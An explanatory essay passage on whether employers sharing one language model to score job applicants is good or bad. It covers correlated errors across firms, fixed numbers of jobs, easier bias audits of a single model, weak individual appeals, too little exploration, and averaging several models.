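A simulation with language models shows why it matters whether we count interviews or jobs. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models score 60 résumés. If every firm is hiring for the same job and interviews the top quarter of applicants, one shared model leaves 75% of applicants with no interview anywhere. When 20 firms each used a different model, about 20% of applicants still got no interview. If each firm had chosen at random, only 0.3% would have been left out.

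But the number of jobs is roughly fixed. Hedden and Raghavan argue that if every firm still fills its vacancies, sharing a model changes who is left without a job but not how many people are. In a second simulation by Kim, Garg and colleagues, each firm hired one person. Applicants who found jobs under a single model were more likely to work at a firm they preferred, because the top candidates had several offers to choose from. Applying to 30 firms instead of one doubled an applicant's chances under a single model, but multiplied them by seven when firms chose at random. A single model therefore gives less of an advantage to people who have time to apply to many firms.

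### What a single rater makes possible

An employer can test a single model far more thoroughly than it can test thousands of managers. For example, the employer can submit the same file under different names or have the model score it a hundred times. If the model turns out to be too harsh, the employer can correct everyone's scores at once.

Bias is also easier to detect in one model that rates everyone than in a manager who rates a few people. Suppose a manager rates ten people, two of whom work part-time. Chance alone would typically move the gap between the two groups' average ratings by about 0.8 standard deviations, so nobody could detect a moderate bias. If a model rates 10,000 people, 2,000 of them part-time, chance would typically move the gap by only 0.025. The gap could still reflect a real difference in the work, but the employer can check by having the model rate files that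 are identical except for working hours.

Such a check has to cover each job separately. Across all the pymetrics positions, Black applicants passed at 90% of the rate of white applicants, above the 80% that American regulators have used as a warning level. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% fell significantly below that level for Black applicants. Researchers could discover this only because one vendor held comparable records for 156 employers.

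Audits are much worse at finding an error about one person. A check of averages won't reveal that the model scored Dana wrongly, and adding a constant to everyone's score won't correct the error. If she appeals and the employer runs the same model again, the second score will contain the same mistake. A useful appeal needs a human reviewer, or at least a model that doesn't tend to make the same errors.

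The mistakes can also go unnoticed. Hedden and Raghavan think the best objection to monoculture is that it explores too little. If every firm rejects the same kind of applicant, nobody finds out that those applicants would have done well. Employers can guard against this by hiring a few low-scoring applicants at random, but each firm has a reason to leave that expense to the others.

### When each consideration weighs more

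Uniform strictness matters most when an organisation compares many people at once, such as when a company awards bonuses and its supervisors differ widely in leniency. It is also more useful when a wrong score has limited consequences and other people will judge the same employee later.

Independence between raters' errors matters more when one score controls access to many opportunities, for example when most employers in an industry screen applicants with the same product. It also matters more for people whose work is unusual, because the model may score it wrongly in the same way every time.

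If employers use the same three models for everyone and average their scores, everyone faces the same standard and the models' separate mistakes partly cancel. In simulations by Hedden and Raghavan, firms that all used the average of many independent estimates hired slightly better people than firms that each used their own estimate. Firms that shared a single estimate did somewhat worse still. Averaging would help less with today's language models, because their errors are far from independent.
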